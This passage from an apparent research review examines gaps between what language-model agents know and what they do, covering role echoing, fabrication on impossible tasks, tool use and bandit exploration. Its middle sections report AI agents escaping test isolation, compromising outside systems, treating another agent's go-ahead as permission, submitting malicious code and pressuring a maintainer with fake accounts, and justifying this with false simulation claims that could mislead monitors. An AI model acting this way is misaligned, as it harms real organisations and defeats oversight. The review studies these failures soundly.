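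Echoing rates in the three sales settings ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model, and customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in every setting, while GPT-5 did so in 2% to 10%. Larger models did not always echo less, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5% of conversations. Rates also varied by setting, with GPT-4o echoing in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply negotiations. They were mostly lower in medical consultations, where some patients' agents began interpreting their own test results.

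Letting a model reason before it replied reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% without reasoning to 32.7% with low reasoning effort, 32.8% with medium and 32.9% with high. If echoing came from too little thought about the task, more effort should have made it rarer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have quite different rates.

### How serious the echoes were

A transaction went through in 93.2% of the conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that completion rates can hide echoing, and the hotel booking above is a clear example. But they looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so the figure does not show that agents close deals as often when they echo as when they don't.

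The rate also combines mistakes with very different consequences. In another booking, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already secured a room for $140 and received the hotel's confirmation. It then repeated the confirmation to the hotel's agent, as if to a guest, and welcomed "Mr. Smith" to the hotel. By contrast, an o3 agent that was supposed to buy battery cells wrote a supplier's formal proposal, with a price of $3.20 per cell and a delivery date. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted 9.6 turns, so many cases may have occurred after the terms were largely settled. Shekkizhar and colleagues do not compare the prices that customers obtained with and without echoing.

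GPT-4o judged which conversations contained echoing. Human reviewers classified 150 of them without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it 91.1% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.82). The detailed figures add up to only 90 conversations. Reviewers found echoing in 39 of the 45 that GPT-4o had flagged and in two of the 45 that it had cleared. If these proportions hold generally, a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 9%, and 70% to about 62%, so the judge's errors do not explain the large differences between models. The overall rate of echoing is less certain, because the rates found by four AI judges on the same sample ranged from 28% to 46%.

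The wording of the role may have caused some of the failures. The shortest prompt begins "You are a customer agent", which a model could easily take to mean a customer *service* agent. More explicit prompts removed this ambiguity by telling the agent that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of conversations with these prompts, so ambiguity can't be the main reason for its failures.

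### Stating the role in every reply

In the most successful remedy, Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to contain a short description of the agent's role, followed by the message. Only the message went to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This figure can't be compared with the 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because they did not test Gemini models with the new format, and some of the GPT models had rarely echoed before the change.

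The format put the self-attribution before the action, so each reply began with a reminder of the role, unlike in the mirror prompt, where the identification came last. Filling in a form may also have made the agents less chatty and so less likely to imitate their partners. Testing a version with an irrelevant first field would separate these two effects.

The experimenters also tried adding the agent's role to one of its own earlier messages every few turns, but this reminder failed. One customer's agent copied the pattern. It told the hotel's agent that its reservation was confirmed, offered further help, and ended the message with "You are a customer agent." It stated its correct role while acting as the hotel's agent, but it was probably just copying text. *SPASM* (2026) proposes a less intrusive approach, in which each agent sees the conversation with its own messages labelled "self"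 and the other agent's labelled "partner".

### Agents that were asked who they were

In the main echoing experiments, when the customer's agent began to speak for the hotel, nobody asked it whom it represented. It may therefore have spoken for the hotel despite correctly identifying itself as the customer's agent, or because it misidentified itself as the hotel's. Researchers could find out by copying the conversation at that point and asking only the copy, so that the answer couldn't remind the original agent of its role.

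The structured replies already allow something close to this comparison, since each has a stated role next to a message. Shekkizhar and colleagues do not report what the role field contained in the 9% of conversations that still failed. If it usually contained "customer", those conversations would be good examples of an attribution-action gap.

The o3 agent in the supply negotiation reasoned "As a customer agent" about asking for quotes, but later wrote a supplier's proposal. It may have identified its role correctly and then acted in the wrong one, though the phrase is ambiguous and comes from the prompt. The agents' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its reply, also seldom mentioned roles.

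More recent work has begun to measure both self-description and conduct. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a "Say-Do gap" to identify agents that promise to follow a rule and then break it under pressure. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, asked agents directly who they were. An incident with Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, prompted the study. After a series of automated check-ins, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else and to treat its user's messages as meant for Paul.

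The cause was the harness, which put Paul's description in the system prompt on the first turn and left it out afterwards, although the conversation history remained. Fraile Navarro recreated this setup in 40 sessions, and in 37 of them the agent ignored the user, treated Paul as someone else or failed in a related way. None of these failures occurred in 20 sessions where the description stayed in the prompt.

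When the user objected, 13 of the 37 agents went back to chatting normally. In follow-up sessions, Fraile Navarro waited for this recovery and then asked "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose prompt still described him. The other recovered agents usually said they were Claude, sometimes adding that "Paul" was the bot's name. In ten more sessions, where the user did not address the agent as Paul, no agent was visibly confused about its identity, yet all ten said they were Claude when asked.

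This mismatch is the reverse of echoing, because the agents' conduct seemed to fit the assigned role but their stated identity did not. The stated identity may not have been wrong, since the model was Claude and its current prompt no longer mentioned Paul. The conduct was also an easy test, because a friendly reply to a greeting looks much the same from Paul as from Claude, whereas a customer who sets the seller's price has clearly left its role. Fraile Navarro revised his scoring after the coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both names, but the original scoring gave a similar result, with none of 18 recovered agents identifying as Paul compared with 15 of 17. He tested one model, mostly in one harness, and asked the question only after the agents' behaviour had returned to normal.

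## Agents that recognise a blocked task and carry on

An agent working in a computer terminal usually keeps a log of what it finds. If its task is impossible, the agent may correctly describe the problem in this log, and researchers can check what it did next. Chen and colleagues, at Salesforce, built tasks where they knew the problem and the right response in advance. In one, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records, but only five ever existed. The agent should report this and stop rather than invent the other six.

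An agent that says "I can't finish this task" is making a self-attribution, but here it is true because the task is impossible. No agent could recover records that never existed. Chen and colleagues score only this kind of limit, which they distinguish from an agent's lack of skill at a task that is possible.

### Feasible and blocked versions of a task

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, and from the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent handles orders for a simulated customer. Chen and colleagues kept each original task and made blocked versions of it by changing a requirement or the environment.

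| Type of blocked task | What is wrong | When the agent can find out | Retail example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Something necessary is missing or unsupported | At the start | The item to exchange is not in the order |
| Ambiguous | The requirements conflict or leave too much open | At the start | The customer wants an item modified but the order kept cancellable |
| Trap | Usable-looking input hides a problem | After the agent has begun | The order turns out to belong to someone else |

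Each environment has 96 blocked tasks. Chen and colleagues used 64 of them to develop improvements and held back the other 32. The agent in the main experiments was GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026.

"Know", "act" and "hold" are measured separately. "Know" is measured by looking for the blocker in the agent's log and by asking, outside the task, how likely it is that the task can be completed. "Act" is scored from what the agent does. For "hold", the agent is asked once, in neutral words, to reconsider.

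### Four milestones and a 43.8-point difference

Chen and colleagues score each attempt at a blocked task on four milestones.

| Milestone | What the agent must do | How it could fail with the eleven records |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the true blocker | It never notices that only five records existed |
| M1 | Avoid fabricating a completed result | It invents six records |
| M2 | Take the prescribed action for abandoning the task | It mentions the problem but never files the required notice |
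| M3 | Take that action and give the right reason | It files the notice but blames a damaged disk |

In the terminal, the notice is a file called infeasible.md. To meet the full standard, the agent must pass all four milestones and write the notice itself.

In a baseline run on the 64 terminal tasks, the agent identified the blocker in 54 (84.4%) and met the full standard in 26 (40.6%). The full standard includes identifying the blocker, so the agent recognised the problem but still fell short in exactly 28 tasks. For the mirror benchmark, the published rates allow only bounds on this count.

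The difference of 43.8 percentage points is still not a causal estimate of how much recognising a blocker changes the agent's chance of stopping properly in a given task. The experiment did not vary recognition, and the tasks in which the agent missed the blocker may have been harder in other ways. One could estimate the effect by telling the agent about the blocker in a random half of the runs.

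The 28 failures may also differ greatly from one another. An agent that tells the user only five records exist but forgets the file counts the same as one that invents six, though only the second has done something its own statement should have ruled out. Recognition in the terminal tasks also depends on cues in the agent's log, so a passing remark that the agent then dropped could count, much as a colour named at any step counts in the mirror benchmark.

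### Who wrote the notice

The harness can affect these scores without any change in what the agent does. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the harness inspected the environment and could write infeasible.md by itself. Valid notices appeared in 53 of the 64 tasks, which would have earned 82.8% on M2. The agent had written none of them, so the authorship check reduced the score to zero.

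A user might be happy with this harness, since a notice is useful wherever it comes from. But the harness provides no evidence that the model stopped because it recognised a blocker. The check rules out only this way of inflating the score. A prompt that told the agent to file a notice whenever it was unsure would still pass, and the unnecessary notices would show up only on the feasible tasks.

### Searching for a better harness

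Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the harness but not the model's weights. They used an existing search program, HarnessX, in which a second copy of GPT-5.5 reads the results and proposes changes to the prompts, the control flow and the stopping rules. Each search ran for eight rounds with three proposals per round and kept the harness that scored best.

Counting only blocked tasks raised the share of terminal tasks that met the full standard from 45.3% to 93.8%. The published gaps between recognition and the full standard can be used to calculate how many blockers the agent recognised.

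| Terminal tasks used in the search, out of 64 | Starting harness | Selected harness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker recognised | 43 | 62 |
| Full standard met | 29 | 60 |
| Blocker recognised, full standard not met | 14 | 2 |

Before the search, the agent met the full standard in 67% of the tasks where it recognised the blocker, and this rose to 97% afterwards. The agent also recognised 19 more blockers, which accounts for roughly half of the 31 extra successes, and the rest came from acting on recognised blockers more reliably. The starting gap was 21.9 points, half that of the earlier baseline with the same model and the same 64 tasks, so the gap depends on the run and the set-up as well as the model.

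The 93.8% is probably too high, because the search chose this harness for its score on the same tasks, with one attempt at each. Chen and colleagues did not fully score the selected terminal harnesses on held-out blocked tasks. They did so for retail, where the same kind of search had raised the score on the tasks it used from 42.2% to 60.9%. A second search also counted success on feasible tasks.

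| Retail tasks held back | Starting harness | Selected on blocked tasks only | Selected on blocked and feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks that met the full standard | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 10 of 32 (31.3%) |
| Feasible tasks solved | 19 of 32 (59.4%) | 9 of 32 (28.1%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| Feasible tasks abandoned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain on blocked tasks disappeared, and the agent solved ten fewer feasible ones. It abandoned none of the feasible tasks, although one would expect a harness selected only for giving up to make an agent give up too often. It attempted them all but got more of them wrong, perhaps because the added checks interfered with ordinary work. The second search avoided this loss, but its two extra successes on blocked tasks could easily be luck.

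The agent's stated judgements did improve on these held-back retail tasks. Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent gave a higher probability of completion to a randomly chosen feasible task than to a randomly chosen blocked one. Guessing would score 0.5. The starting harness scored 0.63 and the one selected on blocked tasks scored 0.86, yet both met the full standard in eight tasks. This is a better example than the 43.8 points of an agent failing to act on what it knows, because its judgement improved while its results did not. But the stated probabilities came from a separate query, and the agent may have judged the task differently while working on it.

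Asking the agent to reconsider had a similar effect. In retail, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and gave up only 2.5% of its right ones. In the terminal tasks, Chen and colleagues also scored what the agent did after being asked to reconsider. None of the runs in which it had failed to stop then met the full standard. The two environments differ too much to compare directly, but it seems easier to get an agent to revise its stated judgement than to stop properly.

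### Blockers that appear late

Traps were the hardest blocked tasks in both environments. The agent succeeded on four of nine traps in the terminal and five of 21 in retail, with the harness selected on both kinds of task and a looser score that did not require the right reason. When the blocker was visible earlier, the agent succeeded on 65% to 97% of tasks in the terminal and about two thirds in retail.

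The agent scored zero with all three harnesses on the 11 retail traps that Chen and colleagues held back. Its eight successes with the starting harness therefore all came from the other 21 blocked tasks, a success rate of 38% on those tasks.

In a trap task, the agent is right to start, but partway through it has to notice a problem, such as an order that belongs to another customer, and stop before it changes anything. By then it may have made a plan and completed several steps, so it might recognise the problem and carry on anyway. The scores don't establish that this happened. Even the looser score requires recognition, so an agent that never noticed the conflict would also get zero.

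### Whether a task needs a tool

An agent must also judge what it can do without help. The answer depends more on the agent itself, since one model may know something that another has to look up. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement in *From Knowing to Acting*, using a method called KAPRO. They first asked a model which of the available tools a task required, without letting it do the task. In a separate run, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it used.

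The study tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 required tools throughout, for example to get live data, and 398 required none, such as translations. The other 368 required tools for only part of the task, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there.

Each judgement and each action was either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Li and colleagues define a directional gap as the share of tasks with a right judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement and a right action. This equals the rate of right judgements minus the rate of right actions, because the tasks where both were right cancel out. The directional gap is therefore an attribution-action gap and has the same weakness. On mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a directional gap of zero because each kind of mismatch occurred in 4.9% of tasks, but it got both the judgement and the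 action wrong in 89.4%.

The table shows two models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The shares are percentages of tasks, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Model | Both right | Right judgement, wrong action | Wrong judgement, right action | Both wrong | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools required** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 53.2 | 43.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | +42.6 |
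| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 92.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 87.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 91.0 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | +3.9 |
| **No tool required** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 6.3 | 1.8 | 38.9 | 53.0 | −37.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 4.8 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 61.8 | +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 6.0 | 23.1 | 14.6 | 56.3 | +8.6 |
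| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 2.8 | 42.0 | 8.3 | 47.0 | +33.7 |

On tasks that required tools, reasoning nearly closed Qwen's gap between naming the right tools and using them correctly. Without reasoning, Qwen named the right tools in 97% of tasks but used them correctly in only 55%. With reasoning, it used them correctly in 95%. Li and colleagues found that the gap was narrower with reasoning in most model families, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model turn a judgement it has already made into the matching tool call.

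The judgements are less impressive than 97% suggests. A model that names a tool whenever tools are available will do well on tasks that require them, and the same version of Qwen was right about only 8% of the tasks that required none. Reasoning made its actions agree with its answers, but the answers showed little knowledge of its own limits. The answer key is also imperfect because Li and colleagues classified each tool once for all models, and a weak model might need a translation tool that a strong one could do without.

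In tasks that required no tool, reasoning widened the gap between Claude's judgement and its actions. The share of tasks in which Claude correctly judged that no tool was needed rose from 29% without reasoning to 45% with it, but the share in which it refrained from using tools fell from 21% to 11%. Li and colleagues treat the unnecessary calls as a failure that reasoning does not fix.

These calls were probably not mistakes. A model can consistently judge that it doesn't need a tool and still use one to check its answer. With reasoning, Claude succeeded on 96% of these tasks, while GPT-5, which refrained most often, succeeded on 61%. The two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-4.1 judged success, so this comparison can't prove that the calls helped. But it gives no reason to think they did harm beyond extra cost and delay. Failing to use a tool that the task requires is much better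 evidence that a model didn't act on a correct judgement.

Even strong models often judged mixed tasks correctly but then took the wrong action. GPT-5 did so in 73.6% of them, and the newer GPT-5.5 in 57.3%. When Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list, this mismatch fell by 16 to 18 percentage points, mostly because the models now got the judgement wrong as well, so a smaller gap between judgement and action can mean that a model is performing worse.

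### Telling models which subjects they are weak in

The mirror robots had to discover their colour before they could act on it. An experiment in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark that doesn't involve mirrors, removes this step by giving models the relevant facts about themselves. Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas and called an area weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then did two-part tasks in which they could answer, use a tool or pass the question on. The failure rate is the share of weak-area parts in which the model answered without help and was wrong.

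| What Wang changed | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model received no information about its own accuracy | 0.600 |
| The model received its own scores | 0.605 |
| The model received its scores and an instruction on how to use them | 0.514 |
| An outside program used the scores to restrict what the model could answer | 0.143 |

Giving models their own scores made no measurable difference to how often they failed. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring. The experiment supports this better than a comparison of confidence and accuracy would, because it directly gave the models the information they might have lacked.

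But it's not obvious that the models should have acted differently. Because the cut-off is a model's own median, about half of its areas count as weak however good it is. A model that is somewhat less accurate in law than in history has no clear reason to skip every legal question, and the second condition included no rule about when to skip. When Wang added an instruction, the failure rate fell by nine percentage points. So the models probably failed partly because they had no policy for using the scores.

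The large drop in the last row also needs careful reading. The outside program made the decision instead of the model, so the model would get no credit for it under Chen and colleagues' authorship check. Passing a question on also never counts as a failure, so a program that passed every question on would reduce the failure rate to zero. The model would not have failed by itself in 38.7% of the cases that Wang's program passed on. With a helper that answered correctly half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a useful gain but far smaller than one would expect from the failure rates. Wang reports the drop in failures as 76% in some places and 62% in others.

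Wang's secondary "knowing-doing index" is a poor measure of the gap between knowing and acting. It subtracts a model's rate of avoiding failures from a measure of how much its accuracy changes when it has to bet on its answers. Wang reads a negative score as a sign that the model knows better than it acts, but a model that never failed would get a strongly negative score. DeepSeek V3, which failed on every weak-area part, has the highest score of the 16 models.

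### Agents that called an action unauthorised

In July 2026, the inability to give up on a task had more serious consequences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

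Many of the tasks may have been blocked in practice. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they improvised during the incident. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the incident, alongside cheating, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals.

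Some agents wrote down objections to what they were doing. One described the use of leaked credentials against an outside company as "arguably unauthorized", but its reasoning ended by returning to the goal of finding a solution, and the intrusion continued. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

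In the last case, the agent changed its judgement before acting, on the word of another agent that had no authority to give permission, so it did not act against its latest judgement. Other agents refused to take part and kept to that. OpenAI quotes examples of each kind but doesn't report how many agents raised an objection and then carried on, so a gap can't be calculated. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt.

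### How a judgement about permission differs

Unlike "I am green", the statement "This is unauthorised" applies a rule to an action. An agent can phrase it as a fact about itself ("I am not allowed to do this"), but whether it is true depends on what other people have permitted. Someone with the right authority could make it false by sending the agent a message giving permission, whereas a message can't change a robot's colour.

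The two judgements also relate differently to the agent's goal. A robot that has to select the cube of its own colour needs the fact that it is green, whereas an agent that respects a limit on its permissions may have to abandon its task. If the agent carries on, it may have used its judgement but given the goal more weight, as a driver can know the speed limit and exceed it. That would be a fault in its priorities, not a failure to connect what it knows with what it does. The eleven-record task falls between the two, because the correct response is an honest report, but giving one means admitting that the agent did not deliver what the user asked for.

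A moral judgement includes a view about what matters. The statement "This attack would harm real people" is mostly a prediction about the world, and it is a reason against the attack only for an agent that gives weight to avoiding harm.

### Asking the model separately

The second incident led to an experiment that compares such a judgement with behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately uses permissive conditions for such tests, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.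 In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the test, in which the researchers observed what the model did and asked it about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, although the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

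Mythos 5's reasoning makes it unclear whether its judgement and actions diverged. During the attacks, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It may have judged the situation differently when asked about it than while pursuing the task, in which case its actions matched its judgement at the time. Or it may have used the simulation claim to excuse something it would have done anyway. Copying a run just before the attack and putting the question only to the copy would help show whether the answer had already changed by then.

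Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They warn that invalid justifications could also make models harder to monitor, since a monitor reading the reasoning would find a stated belief that seems to excuse the action.

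## Correct beliefs followed by wrong choices

The reasoning traces from the AISI incident don't show whether Mythos 5 misjudged its situation or acted against its own judgement. Researchers can distinguish these failures more easily in simple tasks, where they can calculate what an agent should believe and what it should do given that belief. The beliefs in these tasks are mostly about the world, so a mismatch between belief and action is a knowing-doing gap, although one task below also involves beliefs about the agent's own position.

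### A rule for trying new buttons

In a bandit task, a player presses one of several buttons in each round. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player has to discover. The button that has given the best rewards so far is a safe choice, but one the player has hardly tried might give more. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game for 50 rounds.

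A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average reward + α√(log t / N)

Here t is the round, N is the number of times the player has pressed the button, and α sets the size of the bonus. An untried button has an infinite score, so a player following the rule presses every button once before repeating any. The example below simplifies the bonus to √(1/N), as Schmied and colleagues do in their sample calculations.

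| Button | Times pressed | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Yellow | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks yellow. If yellow then gives a reward of −0.50, its score becomes 0.50 and the rule picks blue next, even though green has the best average.

### What the model calculated and what it pressed

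The experimenters asked Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model did this in every round of 64 games. The experimenters counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They called a choice optimal if the chosen button had the highest score of all, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons the model had already tried. The table gives percentages of all decisions.

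| Calculation | Optimal choice | Greedy choice | Other choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

In Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), when the model had worked out which button to press, it pressed that button only 24% of the time. Later work usually cites the share of correct calculations as 87%. Both the conference version and the 2025 preprint give that figure in the main text, but they give 89% in an appendix, and the figures in the table add up to 90%. They also report the greedy share as 58% of all decisions and 64% of those with a correct calculation. These differences don't change the result much.

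Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice is also the optimal one, so for every greedy choice in the table, the model passed over a button it had never pressed. Even with 20 buttons, the most in the study, a player following the rule would have tried them all by round 20. Gemma was still passing over an untried button in at least 65% of rounds. A model that never tries yellow repeats this mistake in every later round, so the 3,200 decisions mostly show one persistent tendency to avoid new buttons and provide far fewer than 3,200 independent pieces of evidence.

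The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. The experimenters got similar results when they told the model that untried buttons should take priority and that an infinite score always beats a finite one.

### Training a model to explore

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on the rewards they earned in the game. After training, the share of buttons that the two-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. The model also became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history. When the history repeated a button up to ten times, the share of choices that copied it fell from 70% to 35%.

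They conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they did not measure the gap before and after training. They measured it only in the 27-billion-parameter model, because the two smaller models had trouble calculating the scores. They report no training results for this largest model.

When the harness made the models press every button once at the start, their results improved more than with any other method. The 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched the UCB rule without any training, so it could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried. This suggests a problem with exploration rather than a general inability to turn beliefs into actions. Models trained to imitate the rule's choices did about as well as the rule, whether or not the training examples included the calculations, so a model can choose correctly here without first stating why.

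The test works poorly on models that can't do the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a three-button version on two seven-billion-parameter models. They reasoned correctly in 14% and 17% of rounds, and in those rounds they pressed the right button 42% and 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random presses. With so few correct calculations, some of which may have been lucky, it is hard to tell how well either model acts on what it knows.

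### A reference that sees only what the agent sees

In a bandit game, researchers can calculate the right choice with a formula. This is rarely possible in longer tasks, so researchers compare an agent's results with those of a reference policy. Many reference policies use information the agent never receives, so the agent's shortfall reflects both missing information and bad decisions. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a task designed to avoid this problem.

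The agent manages inventory for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It pays $20 for every unit of demand it can't meet and $1 a week for every unit in stock or in transit. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15, arrives the next week and is limited to 20 units at a time. Six hidden factors affect the costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the agent reads a report of noisy symptoms of these factors, places an order and writes down its reasons.

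The agent's actions never affect the hidden factors. The simulation fixes every disruption and every noisy reading in advance, so that different policies can face the same 26 weeks.

Two policies mark the ends of the scale. The lower one restocks each week to a fixed level of about 93 units, counting goods in transit, and ignores all the symptoms. The upper one is a program that reads the same weekly reports as the agent and uses Bayes' rule to update a probability for each state of each hidden factor. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short list.

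The canal example shows why an agent should be compared with a policy that has the same information. In the first week, a false alarm and a real closure reduce the number of ships by the same amount. A reference policy with access to the hidden state would send its goods around Africa only when the closure was real. Compared with that policy, an agent that guessed wrong would appear to have made a bad decision, even if its guess was reasonable. The program in STOCKTAKE faces the same uncertainty as the agent, so its costs also include losses from not knowing the hidden state.

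Deb and Krishnan disclose that the program has one advantage over the agent. It uses the exact probabilities behind the simulation, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, while the agent gets only a description in words. Some of an agent's shortfall could therefore still come from less accurate beliefs.

An agent's skill score is

skill = (cost of the symptom-blind policy − cost of the agent) / (cost of the symptom-blind policy − cost of the program)

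In one episode, the symptom-blind policy cost $9,101, the program averaged $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude saved $562 relative to the symptom-blind policy, while the program saved an average of $2,169 by using the symptoms, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. The program does not play perfectly, since agents beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs.

### Equal detection and unequal skill

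Four models each played 50 episodes. A smaller model read their weekly reasons and recorded which factors they named as current problems.

| Model | Disruptions detected | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Episodes cheaper than the symptom-blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
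| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected almost the same share of disruptions, and the two that detected them fastest had the lowest skill, so detection can't explain the differences in cost. DeepSeek did better than the symptom-blind policy more than half the time, but some very expensive episodes made its average negative. Each model played each episode only once, so the results for single episodes are uncertain.

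Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures come mainly from control, not from estimating the hidden state. This is plausible, but naming a factor shows only a fairly crude belief about the state. A manager who writes that the port is congested still has to judge how bad the congestion is and how long it will last, and the scoring does not check those judgements.

Deb and Krishnan also report a knowing-doing rate, which is how often the importer ran out of stock in a week when the agent had correctly named a disruption. It ranged from 24% for Grok to 34% for Claude, and from 34% to 43% in episodes where congestion lasted many weeks. But all four models ran out of stock more often in the disrupted weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed. For Claude, the rates were 34% and 19%. This is probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A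 shortage can also result from an order the agent placed weeks earlier, before there was anything to notice. For these reasons, Deb and Krishnan don't use the rate to rank the models.

### Too little and too much

An agent that recognises a blocked task usually just has to stop, but an agent managing stock has to decide how much to order, and can order too much or too little. In the episode where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26, it diagnosed port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, yet it ordered nothing more by sea because it had 104 units in transit, which it described as four to five weeks of cover. Those units were held up by the congestion. The importer had no stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The reference program kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

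This failure was partly one of belief, although Deb and Krishnan treat it as a correct diagnosis followed by a bad response. Claude detected the congestion but underestimated its consequences, and it based its response on mistaken beliefs about its supplies. Average demand had risen to 30 units a week by then, so 104 units would last about three and a half weeks even if they arrived on time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure correctly but fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, even though demand was about 20 units a week and 117 units were already on their way. The canal soon reopened, but the importer still had to pay for the extra stock. DeepSeek's skill in this episode was −1.45.

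Claude overreacted too. In all nine episodes where it did worse than the symptom-blind policy, it spent more on air freight alone than the difference in cost between them. It placed about nine in ten of those air orders during a real disruption. But flying in a unit costs $15 and saves only $20 if it prevents a missed sale, so air freight pays only when a shortage is quite likely, not whenever there is a disruption.

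GPT-5.4 rarely used the special measures. It never ordered an inspection in 63% of the episodes with quality failures, even though its stated reasons mentioned those failures. Skipping the inspection was often cheaper, though Deb and Krishnan count it as under-reaction. An inspection costs $40. At the worst defect rate in the simulation, a typical batch of 20 units contains about 1.2 defective ones. An inspection recovers about 70% of these, and each saves at most $35 in rework and missed sales, for a total of about $29. GPT-5.4 also had the highest skill of the four, which suggests that rarely using the measures did not hurt its results much.

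### An agent on a small map

STOCKTAKE relies on what agents write about their beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also estimated beliefs from a model's activations. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid. The agent must move left, right, up or down to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is.

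At every step, the model receives the whole map as text, with its own position marked, and is told whether it is carrying the key. Its position and whether it has the key are facts about the agent itself. The model doesn't receive earlier maps or need them, so memory can't explain its mistakes, though it might explain those of the mirror robots. The experiment covered 3,194 decisions across 200 episodes.

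Okcu and colleagues compared the model's state before and after reasoning. For the "before" measurement, they forced the model to choose a move directly from the prompt. For the "after" measurement, they let it reason and then recorded its move.

### Estimating what the model believes and wants

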